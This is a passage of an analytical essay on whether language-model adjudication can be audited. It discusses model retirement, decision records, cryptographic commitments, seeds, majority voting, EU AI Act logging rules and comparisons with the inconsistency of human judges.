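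An audit of past decisions can also mix results from two models if the model was replaced partway through the records. If women's selection rate was 80 percent of men's under the old model and equal to men's under the new one, the audit might report about 90 percent, which is wrong for both models.

Enforcement has also been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective" in December 2025.

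Facchini proposes repeating an audit whenever the model changes, instead of at fixed intervals. This would work well when the provider announces that it has redirected the name to a different model. But someone would first have to detect an unannounced change in serving software, so the rule would also need regular monitoring.

### A decision, an appeal and a later claim

Suppose a tribunal used gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 to decide a sales dispute on September 14, 2025, and the buyer, Susan Miller, lost. The tribunal kept the exact prompt and the decision. A court hears the appeal a year later, and after three years Miller claims that the system was biased against women. The case is invented, but the model's dates are real.

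| Date | Replay | Counterfactual test | Statistical audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 14, 2025: decision | On the system that decided the case | On the same system | On past decisions or new test cases |
| September 14, 2026: appeal | On the same identifier, with changed behavior | On the system as OpenAI serves it in 2026 | On stored decisions |
| September 14, 2028: bias claim | Not possible through OpenAI | Only on another model | On stored decisions |

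On the day of the decision, an auditor could have measured how close the case was and whether Miller's sex affected the outcome, but there was no reason to because no one had complained.

By the appeal, the identifier still returns answers, but they are hard to interpret. Suppose Miller loses in 60 of 100 new runs. The case may have been equally close in 2025, and she was somewhat unlucky that a single run decided it. Or she may have had a 95 percent chance of losing then, and the model has changed since. The new runs can't show which. A test for the effect of her name has the same weakness. In Facchini's audit, the apparent advantage of French names had vanished after a year, so finding no effect of Miller's name in 2026 would not show that it had none in 2025.

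If the tribunal had used the Google or Mistral model from Facchini's first round, the appeal court could not have run even this test, because both companies had withdrawn those models more than three months earlier.

OpenAI's notice of October 14, 2026 gives anyone with a pending case three months to run tests. That does not help Miller if she first suspects bias in 2028, when a newspaper reports that women lose unusually often at this tribunal. By then the model will have been gone for 20 months. Another host may keep it available longer, but if that lasts only 143 more days, as it did for Claude 3 Haiku, access will have ended in June 2027.

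An auditor could give Miller's file to a successor model, but the result would mainly show how the successor treats women. The auditor could still analyze the tribunal's stored decisions statistically, if there are enough of them and they record each claimant's sex and the strength of the evidence. Miller might then prove that women lost more often than men with comparable claims, but, like McCleskey, she could not show that her sex had affected her own case.

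## Records and controls that could make a decision replayable

Susan Miller could not test for bias in her own case because OpenAI had retired the model that decided it. Several safeguards could have kept that test possible, but most have to be in place before the decision. American public bodies have a legal reason to adopt them, because a person who cannot check a calculation may be able to challenge the decision based on it.

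### Why Houston's teachers could challenge their scores

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated teachers partly by how much their students' test scores grew compared with the state average. SAS, a software company, calculated the scores and kept its method secret, even from the district. Each rating depended on the score divided by its standard error, and a result below −2 meant the lowest of five ratings. The district aimed to retain no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

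The teachers' union sued, and the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes how little of the scoring anyone could check. The district admitted that it never audited the scores and that any teacher who tried to reproduce one would fail. The union's expert couldn't reproduce the scores either, despite having much more access to the code than a teacher would. The district also told teachers that correcting one person's data would require paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, which could change other teachers' scores.

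The court followed a 1982 appeal decision, *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*. Two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over positive drug tests, and their urine samples had been destroyed by the time they wanted a second test. The appeal court held that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, entitled them "to test on their own behalf". Neither a description of the laboratory's methods nor the chance to cross-examine its director was enough. A litigant who wants to retest a decision made by a retired model is in much the same position.

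The district argued that teachers had no right to reproduce their scores "down to the last decimal point". The court answered that an error of one hundredth of a point could change a rating. A rounding difference can likewise change a language model's verdict in a close case.

The court only allowed the due process claim to go to trial, and it rejected the teachers' other claims, including the argument that the scores measured teaching too poorly for their use to be rational. The district could therefore constitutionally use a crude measure, but possibly not one that nobody could verify. The case then settled (Education Week, 2017). Due process binds public bodies, so it generally would not help a party to a private arbitration.

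The court said the remedy for a secret algorithm that denies due process is to overturn the policy of using it, and it did not order SAS to reveal its code. According to an American Federation of Teachers press release, the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on these scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. A public tribunal that rents a secret model could face the same problem.

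### What to record

The cheapest safeguard is a complete record of each decision.

| What to store | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact prompt, with the instruction, summaries and briefs | A retyped version may produce a different verdict |
| Retrieved documents, searches and other tool use | They are part of the input, and the sources may change later |
| Settings, including the effort level and any seed | Defaults differ between models and can change |
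| The identifier requested and the model the provider reports using | A mismatch reveals a redirection |
| Every output, including discarded drafts | The draft on file may be the one somebody preferred |
| The human decision-maker's edits | A replay of the model cannot explain them |

Search records are easy to overlook. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, asked Claude Fable 5 whether a US agency had properly answered objections to a change in its environmental rules. In 18 minutes the model searched the 88,800 comments the agency had received and wrote a memorandum with citations, but its search log showed that it had retrieved only the top ten results for each query. A judge who saw only the memorandum would not have known what the model might have missed.

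Arbel and Hoffman want anyone who offers a model's answer as evidence to also disclose the "harness", meaning the software around the model and the tools it could use. A model with web access might find pages about the parties. If an auditor replays the case a year later, the model might also find a news report of the original decision.

Storage costs very little. The 35,000 tokens of input and output in the earlier cost estimate come to about 140 kilobytes of text, so 10,000 such cases would take 1.4 gigabytes, not counting scanned exhibits. Building the logging system costs more. Ho and Martin suggest that courts run their own interface to several companies' models, which would record the model and version used. Stanford University runs such an interface, though not for judging, for nearly 40,000 people. It needs one or two full-time engineers, some part-time help, and tens of thousands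 of dollars a month for the models.

Ho and Martin also want contracts to forbid the companies from keeping any of a court's data. This protects confidential deliberations, but the court may then have the only copy.

A good record lets an auditor replay a decision with the same facts and wording, but it doesn't ensure that the model is the same. Recording the model name that the provider reports isn't enough, because the model's behavior can change under the same name. Facchini therefore recommends storing the model identifier requested, the name reported and a fingerprint, a code from the provider that should change when the serving system does.

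### Making the record hard to alter

Anyone with access to a log can rewrite it. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, propose a cryptographic commitment, which they compare to a sealed envelope. Software computes a short code from a file, and a key that can later prove the two match. The tribunal publishes the code and keeps the file and the key. Nobody can work out the file's contents from the code, and after any change to the file, the two no longer match.

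An auditor can determine whether anyone altered a file after publication by checking it against its code, without running the model. In the earlier example of 10 secretly reversed verdicts among 1,000, this check would find exactly the 10 changed files, with no innocent mismatches. Each code takes up at most about 256 bytes, so a tribunal could publish the codes for 10,000 decisions in under three megabytes.

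The tribunal's software has to publish the code as soon as the model answers. If a clerk can edit the file first, the commitment will protect a false record. If the tribunal loses or destroys a file, Kroll and colleagues suggest, a court could assume that its contents were unfavorable to the tribunal, as American courts may already do when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence.

In principle, a provider could go further and use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular model produced a particular answer from a particular prompt, without revealing the model's parameters. That would answer the trade-secret objection in the Houston case. But Kroll and colleagues warn that their methods can be inefficient for some applications, and a language model performs billions of calculations for every token.

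### Keeping the model

If a tribunal stores its own copy of an open-weight model, a provider cannot retire that copy, redirect requests to another model or silently update it. Facchini writes that the classic audit then applies again, because the organization that answers for the system also controls it. With deterministic inference and the same hardware and serving software, a replay should reproduce the original text exactly.

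A stored copy also protects the auditor from special treatment by the provider. Ho and Martin recall that Uber identified police regulators using its app and showed them a simulated version full of "phantom cars" that never arrived. A provider could similarly recognize a court's account and give it a different model. With a stored copy, the auditor can check that the files are the ones that decided the case.

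A model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, so storing it is also cheap. Running it requires expensive machines and people to maintain them. South Korea's Supreme Court is spending more than $7 million to develop its own sentencing model, trained on internal court data. Downloading an existing model should cost far less because someone else has already paid for most of the training. But Ho and Martin doubt that US courts could build such a system, since they are short of staff and struggle with basic document management.

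The court might also have to accept a weaker model. Ho and Martin point out that the best commercial models can't be downloaded, though the gap between them and downloadable models seems to be narrowing. A tribunal would then have to decide how much accuracy to give up to make its decisions replayable. The difference may hardly matter for unpaid invoices, but it could be significant in a complicated construction dispute.

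Alternatively, a court could rely on the provider to keep the model. Since a published promise like Anthropic's gives litigants no right to a rerun, the court could ask for a contract that guarantees reruns until the time for appeals and related claims has passed. Ho and Martin recommend that courts negotiate together and require notice of material changes, but they concede that even a contract for the whole federal judiciary might be small compared with a mid-sized company's.

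A tribunal can switch to a better model for new cases and keep a copy of the old one for audits, as long as it also keeps equipment that can run that copy.

### Seeds that nobody can redraw

A complete, unaltered record of a run can still hide a dishonest choice. Suppose the model finds for the buyer in 90 percent of runs, but an official wants the seller to win. The official can run the case until a draft favors the seller, then file only that draft, with its genuine prompt and settings. This takes ten runs on average and costs about $4.40.

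Kroll and colleagues describe the risk that an official could rerun any randomized decision until it gives the result they want. This risk also harms honest officials, because they cannot easily prove that they ran the program only once. Recording the seed helps, but if the official chooses it, trying 20 seeds is no different from running the program 20 times.

Kroll and colleagues would create the seed by combining numbers from several sources. In the sales dispute, the tribunal could choose a secret number in January and publish a commitment to it. The buyer and the seller would each add a number to their filings. Once the filings closed, software would combine all three numbers with the case number and a number from a public source, such as the random values that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes every few minutes.

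The tribunal could not steer the result because it fixed its own number before it saw the others, and the parties could not because they would not know the tribunal's number. Even if a party colluded with someone at the tribunal, the public number would still be unpredictable. The case number prevents an official with a fixed list of seeds from reordering the cases to give a favored party a helpful seed.

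Language models create another loophole, because adding a comma to the prompt can change the output just as changing the seed can. The tribunal therefore has to commit to the entire prompt before the public number appears.

This method works only if the tribunal can set the seed and run deterministic inference. With a commercial model that offers neither, the tribunal can at least log every request and compare the log with the provider's usage records. If the provider counted ten requests for a case and the file contains one draft, somebody has to explain the other nine requests.

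A fair draw can still produce an unlucky result, and the procedure does not make the model fair. *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (Kim, 2017), a reply to Kroll and colleagues, argues that randomization cannot guarantee the absence of bias, since bias often comes from broader social processes rather than from the code.

### A fixed and published template

The tribunal should also fix the wording of the instruction that goes with every case. Otherwise an official could reword it until the model gave the desired answer, and the record would show only the final wording. A fixed template also meets two of Kroll and colleagues' conditions for procedural regularity, that the decision-maker applies the same policy to everyone and records that policy before knowing whom it will affect. If the tribunal improves the template, it can give the new version a number and a date and use it only for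 cases filed later.

Publishing the template lets the parties object to it in advance, but it also lets them test their briefs against it. A company that sues thousands of customers could run a hundred versions of its standard brief through the same model and file the one that won most often, which an individual customer probably would not do. Kroll and colleagues discuss the same problem with tax audits, where people who know the selection rule can adapt their returns to avoid being audited.

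A tribunal that worries about this could publish only a commitment to the template and show the text to a court or auditor on request. That would still prove that nobody changed the template for a particular case. But the parties would lose the chance to challenge a badly worded instruction before it affected them, which seems the greater problem for a public court.

Even a perfect template covers only the tribunal's own words, not the briefs or the summary of the facts.

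### Naming the model in the contract

Arbel and Hoffman's sample "Choice of Model" clause refers questions about a missing or ambiguous term to "Model X, version Y or any successor", applied to the contract under a specified procedure. They compare the clause to existing contracts that adopt an industry's technical standards or name a dictionary to define disputed words.

The words "or any successor" keep the clause usable after the provider retires the model, but they give up replay. Arbel and Hoffman expect careful parties to run the contract through the model before signing, to see how it would fill the gaps. Suppose a buyer and a seller do this in 2025 with gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 and sign a five-year supply contract. Because OpenAI is retiring that model, a dispute in 2029 would go to a successor that neither party had tested.

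Arbel and Hoffman think courts should read a clause that names a model without a version as covering later versions too. They cite a 2006 federal decision that treated a contract's reference to industry rules as including later revisions. Parties who want the model as it was when they signed would have to say so. But a retired commercial model, unlike an old dictionary, may no longer be available to anyone. A clause that specifies the version is therefore safest when the model is open-weight and each party keeps a copy.

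Courts might not enforce such clauses. The clauses also suit negotiated commercial contracts better than consumer contracts, where one side would choose the model and the other would probably never read the clause.

### Taking a majority of several runs

A tribunal can also reduce the effect of chance by running each case several times and adopting the most common verdict. If the claimant wins one run with probability p, and the runs are independent, the claimant wins a majority of n runs with probability

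P = Σₖ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the sum covers every k greater than n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. An odd n avoids ties.

| Claimant's chance in one run | Majority of 9 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 62% | 84% |
| 60% | 73% | 98% |
| 90% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

When the claimant has a 90 percent chance of winning any single run, the majority of nine runs almost always gives the same result. Nine runs help much less when that chance is 60 percent. Two single runs then disagree 48 percent of the time, two majorities of 9 disagree 39 percent of the time, and two majorities of 101 disagree 4 percent of the time. At the earlier price, 101 runs cost about $44. If the chance is 51 percent, getting a majority for the claimant 95 percent of the time takes about 6,800 runs, which cost about $3,000.

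Voting also makes it harder, in clear cases, to rerun the model until it gives a preferred answer. The official who needed ten runs to get a draft in the seller's favor would need about 1,100 votes of nine runs each, costing more than $4,400. But when the seller wins 40 percent of runs, four votes would usually be enough, so the tribunal still needs a record of every run.

Repeated runs all use the same prompt, so voting cannot correct for its wording. In a close case, voting makes the problem worse, because a modest difference between two wordings can then decide the outcome almost every time. Suppose the buyer wins 60 percent of runs under one fair description of the facts and 40 percent under another. If the majority of 101 runs decides the case, the buyer wins 98 percent of the time under the first description and 2 percent under the second.

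Majority voting can also amplify bias when a case is close. If male buyers win 53 percent of runs in such a case and female buyers win 47 percent, taking the majority of 101 runs widens the gap from 6 points to about 46 (73 percent against 27). In a one-sided case, where the figures are 90 and 84 percent, voting practically eliminates the gap. The overall effect therefore depends on how many close cases the tribunal decides, and contested cases are often close.

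Voting across runs does not correct a mistake that every run makes. GPT-4.1 applied the wrong state's law in every Wyoming version of the car accident case, so a vote would have produced the same error.

A tribunal could instead spread the votes over several approved wordings, which would average out differences among those wordings but not others. It could also use several models. Three models that are each right 88 percent of the time would produce a correct majority 96 percent of the time if their errors were independent. Arbel and Hoffman found that their models' errors were strongly correlated, so the real gain would be smaller. Their panel failed to reach a strict majority on 8 of 119 contracts, so Arbel and Hoffman want any clause naming a panel to include a rule for ties.

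Runs that favor the same party may do so for different reasons. Suppose the seller wins five of nine runs, three because the goods met the contract and two because the buyer complained too late. In the first three, the complaint was in time, and in the other two, the goods were defective. The buyer wins the remaining four runs on both points. The goods are therefore defective in six of the nine runs and the complaint is in time in seven, so a vote on each issue favors the buyer, but a vote on the result favors the seller. The tribunal has to choose between these methods in advance, because it could otherwise pick whichever produced the result it preferred.

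### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if courts use it for help in researching and interpreting facts and law and in applying the law to a case. Similar uses in arbitration and other alternative dispute resolution are also high-risk. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The supplier and the tribunal must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months.

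Keeping logs for six months would not have helped Miller, whose appeal came after a year. A tribunal could hardly argue that six months suits its purpose if appeals often take longer, but the Act leaves room for dispute. The Act also does not expressly require a court's system to log the exact prompt or the model version, though it arguably requires both, because the logs must be adequate for identifying risks and monitoring how the system operates. It lists minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits.

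These duties do not apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation postponed them by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, but did not change the obligations on risk management, data governance and human oversight. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the amendment mostly cosmetic and argues that the EU has only gained time. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026.

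Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that an organization that repurposes someone else's AI system for a high-risk use takes on the obligations of a provider. A court that wrote its own template for a general-purpose chatbot and had it draft judgments might well take on those obligations. It would then have to monitor the system over its lifetime, even though another company controlled the underlying model. Facchini reads the EU AI Act as setting no notice period for changes to that model.

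In the United States, Ho and Martin's proposals to record versions and require notice of changes are only recommendations. The federal judiciary issued interim guidance on AI in July 2025 but has not published it, so litigants cannot tell whether it covers version records. In a 2026 survey of 112 federal judges that Ho and Martin cite, more than 60 percent had used an AI tool in their work, and nearly a quarter had no official policy on AI use. The American Arbitration Association promises that parties will know how the decision is made, but its published answers about the AI Arbitrator do not mention recording the model version.

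A record would matter most when a party suspects that a model decided the case without anyone saying so. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, which Arbel and Hoffman mention, a party asked a California federal court to set aside an award, alleging that the arbitrator had used ChatGPT to write parts of it. The court dismissed the petition in December 2025 for jurisdictional reasons and did not consider the allegation. The arbitrator's ChatGPT history, if it still existed, could probably have shown whether the allegation was true.

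## Whether a spread of possible verdicts can be audited, and how human judges compare

Suppose the tribunal in Susan Miller's case had stored the exact prompt and its own copy of the model, so that neither the wording nor the version could change. If the model samples at random, a rerun might still give a different verdict. Defenders of the auditability argument can fairly reply that the system still has a fixed probability of finding for Miller. An auditor can estimate that probability by running her case many times, which nobody can do with a human judge.

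### A fixed probability for each verdict

On this view, randomness doesn't prevent an audit, but the auditor should measure the probability of a verdict instead of looking for a single right output. If Miller wins 60 of 100 runs, the finding is that she had a roughly 60 percent chance of winning.

*Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (Cooper, Frankle and De Sa, 2022) urges legal scholars to consider the whole distribution of possible outcomes for machine learning in general, as well as the individual decisions and error rates they usually look at. It gives the example of a program that trains credit-scoring models. Each training run on a different part of the data produces a slightly different model, so every applicant has a spread of possible scores. If two applicants' spreads overlap, some of the models will distinguish between them and others won't. Examining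 only the model the bank chose would not reveal this.

In this example the randomness comes from training, and Cooper and colleagues treat a finished model as deterministic. Hosted language models usually aren't deterministic, so the distribution of possible verdicts also matters each time the model answers.

Cooper and colleagues' point about training also weakens a check that Kleinberg and colleagues proposed, in which an outside expert repeats a firm's training to see whether the firm sabotaged its algorithm. Cooper's group cites experiments by Qian and others, who trained models repeatedly with identical procedures, data and software seeds. Measures of fairness still varied by up to 12.6 percent, and in some cases one model met a US legal threshold that another failed. An expert whose retrained model was fairer than the firm's would therefore have to train several more before concluding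 that the firm had sabotaged its algorithm.

The reply also has a limit. Cooper and colleagues call a process stochastic if probability theory can describe its outcomes, and they point out that some unpredictable processes aren't stochastic. Sampling is stochastic because the software draws each token from probabilities it has just computed. Rounding that depends on a server's traffic may not be, since it need not follow a fixed probability. A hundred runs on a quiet Sunday night therefore measure how the system behaves under light traffic, and it may behave differently when the server is busy.

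Rounding alone should barely change the probability of a verdict when the model is sampling. An unannounced change to a provider's filters or settings could change it much more. An auditor can check for both by spreading the runs over a week. If Miller wins 70 of 100 runs on Sunday and 50 of 100 on Monday, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 250 tests, and the combined figure of 60 percent would probably describe neither day. A tribunal that runs its own copy with deterministic inference avoids the problem because only the seed varies.

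### Thirty definitions of "physically restrained"

Kevin Newsom, a US appeals court judge, defended variation in a similar way after experimenting with chatbots. He had helped decide the case of Joseph Deleon, who pointed a gun at a cashier, took the money and left within about a minute, apparently without touching anyone. Federal sentencing guidelines call for a higher offense level if a robber "physically restrained" someone. In *United States of America v. Joseph Deleon*, Judge Rosenbaum (2024) held for the court that its precedents required the increase. Newsom agreed with the result and wrote separately about using language models to find the ordinary meaning of the phrase.

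Newsom had asked Claude for that meaning twice and received slightly different answers, which worried him because a printed dictionary doesn't change within seconds. He then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same question ten times each, using a new chat each time. The 30 answers differed in length and examples, but all described the use of tangible force, either by bodily contact or with something like handcuffs. Newsom called this their "common core".

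Newsom decided that the variation counted in the models' favor. If a researcher could ask every speaker of American English what the phrase means, the answers would also differ in wording but share a core, and in his view that core is the ordinary meaning. Models trained on real people's language should therefore give answers that vary slightly.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *LLM AIs as Tools for Empirical Textualism?*, a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, rejects the comparison with surveys because a survey collects answers from many people, whereas repeated queries collect many answers from one model. The post calls the result "the opinion of the one", not "data from the many". It also argues that facts don't change when someone disputes them. The critics asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping, a question from an earlier case of Newsom's,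 and it answered yes. When they replied that this seemed incorrect and asked again, it answered no. When they asked the same question 100 times without pushback, they got 68 versions of yes, 18 of no, and 14 answers that it could be under certain conditions.

This is a strong objection to using models as evidence of what words mean. The 68 percent is how often ChatGPT answers yes, and nobody has established that a similar share of English speakers would agree. But an auditor of a language-model adjudicator wants to know how often the model answers yes. The critics' hundred queries are a good measurement of that, accurate to within about 9 percentage points.

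Newsom's experiment helps the auditor less because he asked for a definition rather than a verdict. As he noted, other researchers had asked models to apply a term to the facts of a case, but he had not asked whether Deleon restrained the cashier. The trampoline question does require applying a word to facts, and its answers were split. Two of the hundred answers picked at random would fall into different categories 49 percent of the time.

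The two experiments used different words and partly different models, so they don't prove that definitions are steadier than verdicts. But definitions could be steadier, because thirty of them can differ in detail and still agree in substance, while a verdict that the cashier was restrained contradicts a verdict that he was not. Even a shared definition can leave the verdict open. Several of ChatGPT's definitions mention limiting someone's movement with "devices", and Deleon's lawyer and the prosecutor could argue at length about whether a gun pointed across a counter is one.

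### A 60 percent chance of winning

If Miller lost and the auditor reported that she had a 60 percent chance of winning, she could fairly object that her case was decided by lottery, however precisely the auditor measured the odds. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) makes the same complaint when it compares language models to James Shull, a Virginia judge who decided a dispute by tossing a coin.

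Judge James Michael Shull tossed a coin twice in open court to decide which of two parents would have their child for most of a holiday. He later said that he had wanted to encourage the parents to work it out themselves, and that neither had objected. Justice Keenan (2007), in *Judicial Inquiry and Review Commission of Virginia v. James Michael Shull*, wrote for the state's supreme court that such conduct subjects litigants to "games of chance" without regard to the evidence or the law. The court removed him from office for the coin toss and other misconduct. He had also telephoned a hospital about disputed evidence without involving the parties, and had twice made a woman lower her trousers in the courtroom to show a wound. The court called his conduct at that hearing "even more egregious".

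*Randomization in Adjudication* (Samaha, 2009) describes how Helen Brown, a Michigan judge, had to decide whether two children would spend Christmas Eve with their father or their grandparents. She heard both sides, found their arguments "equally compelling" and flipped a coin. The state's high court censured her, although she also faced a separate charge about a charity. Samaha considers her choice perfectly rational. Nobody would have disciplined a judge who broke the tie with an unstated preference for fathers or for older couples.

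A language model differs from a coin because the evidence and arguments affect the odds. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had a legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model found for opposite parties. The expert found none of the analysis unsound; the answers differed in how much weight they gave the arguments. The objection that a coin toss ignores the evidence and the law therefore doesn't apply well to a model. A model is closer to what Samaha calls a weighted lottery, a compromise between giving everyone equal chances and deciding on the merits.

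Civil courts, however, don't award wins in proportion to the strength of a case. Samaha points out that having to prove a claim more likely than not is different from having a 50 percent chance of winning regardless of proof. If the evidence makes it 60 percent likely that the buyer is right, the buyer should win every time. Across 100 such disputes, a tribunal that always finds for the buyer will be correct in about 60. One that finds for the buyer in a random 60 percent will be correct in about 52, because 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The model's 60 percent may not equal the probability that the buyer is right, but if it does, deciding each dispute by a single run would produce about eight fewer correct decisions per hundred than always finding for the buyer. A majority vote over many runs would remove most of that difference.

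American law offers other evidence that courts don't accept fair odds in place of a decision. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let a court try a random sample of claims and extend the results to the rest (Abramowicz 2025, *Random Sampling of and in Adjudications*). The Court called this "Trial by Formula", and no justice defended it, not even those who dissented on other points. Abramowicz also discusses a proposal by David Rosenberg and Steven Shavell to dismiss half of all lawsuits by coin flip and double the damages in the other half. A $10,000 claim would be worth as much as before on average, and defendants would have the same reason to be careful, but half of the people with good claims would receive nothing.

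The comparison is imperfect, because sampling leaves some plaintiffs' evidence unheard, while a language model reads every file. But in both cases the risk falls unevenly. A company with 1,000 disputes and a 60 percent chance in each can expect to win between about 570 and 630, while each of its customers has only one case to win or lose. Abramowicz would let plaintiffs voluntarily pool their claims and share the proceeds, which spreads the risk among them. That could work for overcharged customers, but hardly for a parent who wants to see a child at Christmas, because there are no proceeds to share.

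Randomness can also change which cases people bring. Kellogg Insight's *Is It a Coin Flip or Is It Justice?* (2025) explains a mathematical model by Alvaro Sandroni and Leo Katz in which clear cases tend to settle, so judges see mostly balanced ones. A judge gains little from studying balanced cases closely and might as well rule arbitrarily. But once litigants notice, they bring hopeless cases hoping for a lucky ruling, and the judge has to pay attention again. A language model that gave hopeless claims even a 5 percent chance of winning would create the same incentive. A $10,000 claim would be worth $500 on average, well above a $100 filing fee.

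Sandroni is more optimistic about human courts. He argues that rulings that look like coin flips may be a sign of a healthy system in which only evenly balanced disputes reach a judge. This partly excuses inconsistency in close cases, whether a person or a model decides them.

### The lottery that assigns judges

Judges punish the use of coin tosses to decide cases, yet courts mostly assign cases to judges at random. Samaha finds this odd because judges differ in competence and ideology, so random assignment effectively randomizes the result in some cases. If six of a court's ten judges would find for Miller, she has a 60 percent chance of winning when she files, the same as she had with the model.

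Samaha still defends drawing judges at random, because no litigant deserves the best judge more than another and a draw shares out good judging fairly. It also roughly preserves the mix of judges that the political process appointed. Another difference between drawing a judge and drawing a verdict is that once Miller knows who her judge is, her lawyer can address that judge's doubts, and one person has to decide and defend the decision.

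Samaha also argues that randomly assigning cases to judges creates a natural experiment, which makes human courts easier to audit than the auditability argument suggests. If each judge receives a similar mix of cases, differences between their average decisions reflect the judges. Anderson, Kling and Stith compared the prison sentences given by federal judges with comparable caseloads. In 1986–87, two typical judges' averages differed by about 17 percent, or 4.9 months. In 1988–93, after the federal sentencing guidelines took effect, the gap was about 11 percent, or 3.9 months.

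A judge who is harsh on fraud and lenient on robbery can have the same average as a colleague with the opposite habits, so averages can hide large differences between judges. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein drew wide attention to unwanted differences between judgments of the same problem in their book *Noise* (2021). Their main legal example is a 1981 study in which 208 federal judges proposed sentences for the same 16 invented cases. Two randomly chosen judges differed by more than 3.5 years on average, according to an essay on the Chile California Council's website. The average sentence was seven years, according to a UBS article in which Kahneman calls the variability "really appalling". SADO's *Sentence Noise and Decision Hygiene*, which discusses the book's chapter on sentencing, mentions judges' cognitive styles and extraneous circumstances among the causes.

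These figures may exaggerate how judges behave in real cases. *Noise in judicial decision‐making* criticizes earlier studies for relying on short hypothetical cases with nothing at stake, and for mixing judges with very different levels of experience. It instead studies early-career judges in Poland, using a 390-minute sentencing task from an exam that affected their careers. Uhl, a doctoral student, has similar doubts, according to an article from the University of Cambridge. Busy judges may give an invented case little thought, and a researcher could mistake their inattention for inconsistency.

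The 1981 study also compared different judges with one another. The equivalent for language models is giving one file to several models, not running one model twice. The gap of 3.5 years is therefore not comparable to a model's run-to-run variation, which comes from a single adjudicator.

### One judge, two similar cases

It is much harder to find out how often a human judge would decide the same case differently on another day. A 2011 study found that judges were more lenient after meal breaks, but critics have suggested that how the cases were scheduled could explain the pattern.

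In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions made in Harris County, Texas, between 2020 and 2025, and analyzed 21 of the magistrates. In each case the magistrate either released the defendant on a personal bond, which is a promise to return to court, or set a sum of money as a condition of release. The researchers matched each sampled decision with one by the same magistrate and one by a colleague, in cases where the defendants had similar charges, ages and criminal histories.

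The same magistrate reached the same result in 76 percent of the pairs overall, and most individual magistrates did so in 60 to 80 percent. Different magistrates agreed only about 55 percent of the time. At first sight, a defendant's result depended heavily on which magistrate heard the case, and even a single magistrate was far from consistent.

The 76 percent is a rough proxy and could be too low or too high. Cases with similar records can differ in ways that justify different decisions, which makes magistrates look less consistent than they were. For example, two files might both say "family assault" although the magistrate had read that one victim suffered much worse injuries. On the other hand, Manchanda and colleagues first removed about 18 percent of the cases because no simple rule explained the decision. They checked 100 of these by hand and traced them all to errors on forms, missing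 records or details outside the data. Removing them was reasonable for finding each magistrate's usual rule, but it probably raised the consistency figures.

Magistrates also refused a personal bond in 82.5 percent of cases, and when one answer is so common, many decisions will match by chance. Two magistrates who each refused a random 82.5 percent of defendants would agree 71 percent of the time (0.825² + 0.175²). One who refused a random 90 percent would match his own decisions 82 percent of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because the removals changed the mix of cases and magistrates differ in how often they refuse. But 50 percent, which Manchanda and colleagues treat as random guessing, is too low a benchmark for a magistrate who nearly always gives the same answer.

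Comparing the 76 percent with a language model's flip rate can't show that the model is steadier, because a rerun uses an identical file, while the Harris County cases were only similar. A fair comparison would take pairs of similar cases that the model had decided, match them on the same recorded features, and count how often the results agreed. Differences in how the lawyers had written up the two cases would then count against the model, as they may have counted against the magistrates.

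The study also shows how much an auditor can learn about human decision-makers. After the removals, small decision trees, with at most five questions on any path, reproduced at least 85 percent of the decisions of 17 of the 21 magistrates. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the trees for one magistrate and those for another predicted different results in 94 percent of cases. An auditor could also change a defendant's age in a tree and see whether the prediction changes. But this tests the tree rather than the magistrate, who might not have changed the decision in that defendant's case even if the tree describes 85 percent of their decisions correctly.

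### Whether matching human judges is enough

Kleinberg and colleagues argued that algorithms would be easier to audit than people. If a language model is at least as consistent as a judge, critics can't reasonably reject it just for being random, but that doesn't show that it is easier to audit. If models and judges are equally unpredictable, anyone who prefers the model needs another reason, such as speed, cost, or GPT-5's accuracy in applying the expected law in the car accident case.

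Manchanda and colleagues still describe the advantage in its original form, which is that an algorithm scores two identical cases the same way and a judge may not. By "algorithm" they mean a simple formula whose factors and weights anyone can read. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, help explain this consistency. A typical risk-assessment tool is consistent partly because it uses only recorded facts, such as age and previous convictions. A judge can also consider things nobody recorded, such as signs of remorse, but may be swayed by irrelevant ones, such as a defendant's demeanor or the judge's own fatigue.

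A language model doesn't get tired, but in other respects it is more like a human judge than a points table. It can take account of an apology in a letter or an unusual excuse for a late delivery, which no points table has a box for. Because it reads the whole file, it can also respond to the order of the briefs or a change of phrase. Developers can try to reduce this sensitivity, but they can't eliminate it without losing the benefit of having the model read everything.

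The model has one advantage over a judge, even if it is just as random. An auditor can measure its randomness in a particular case, as long as someone has preserved the prompt's wording and the model version.

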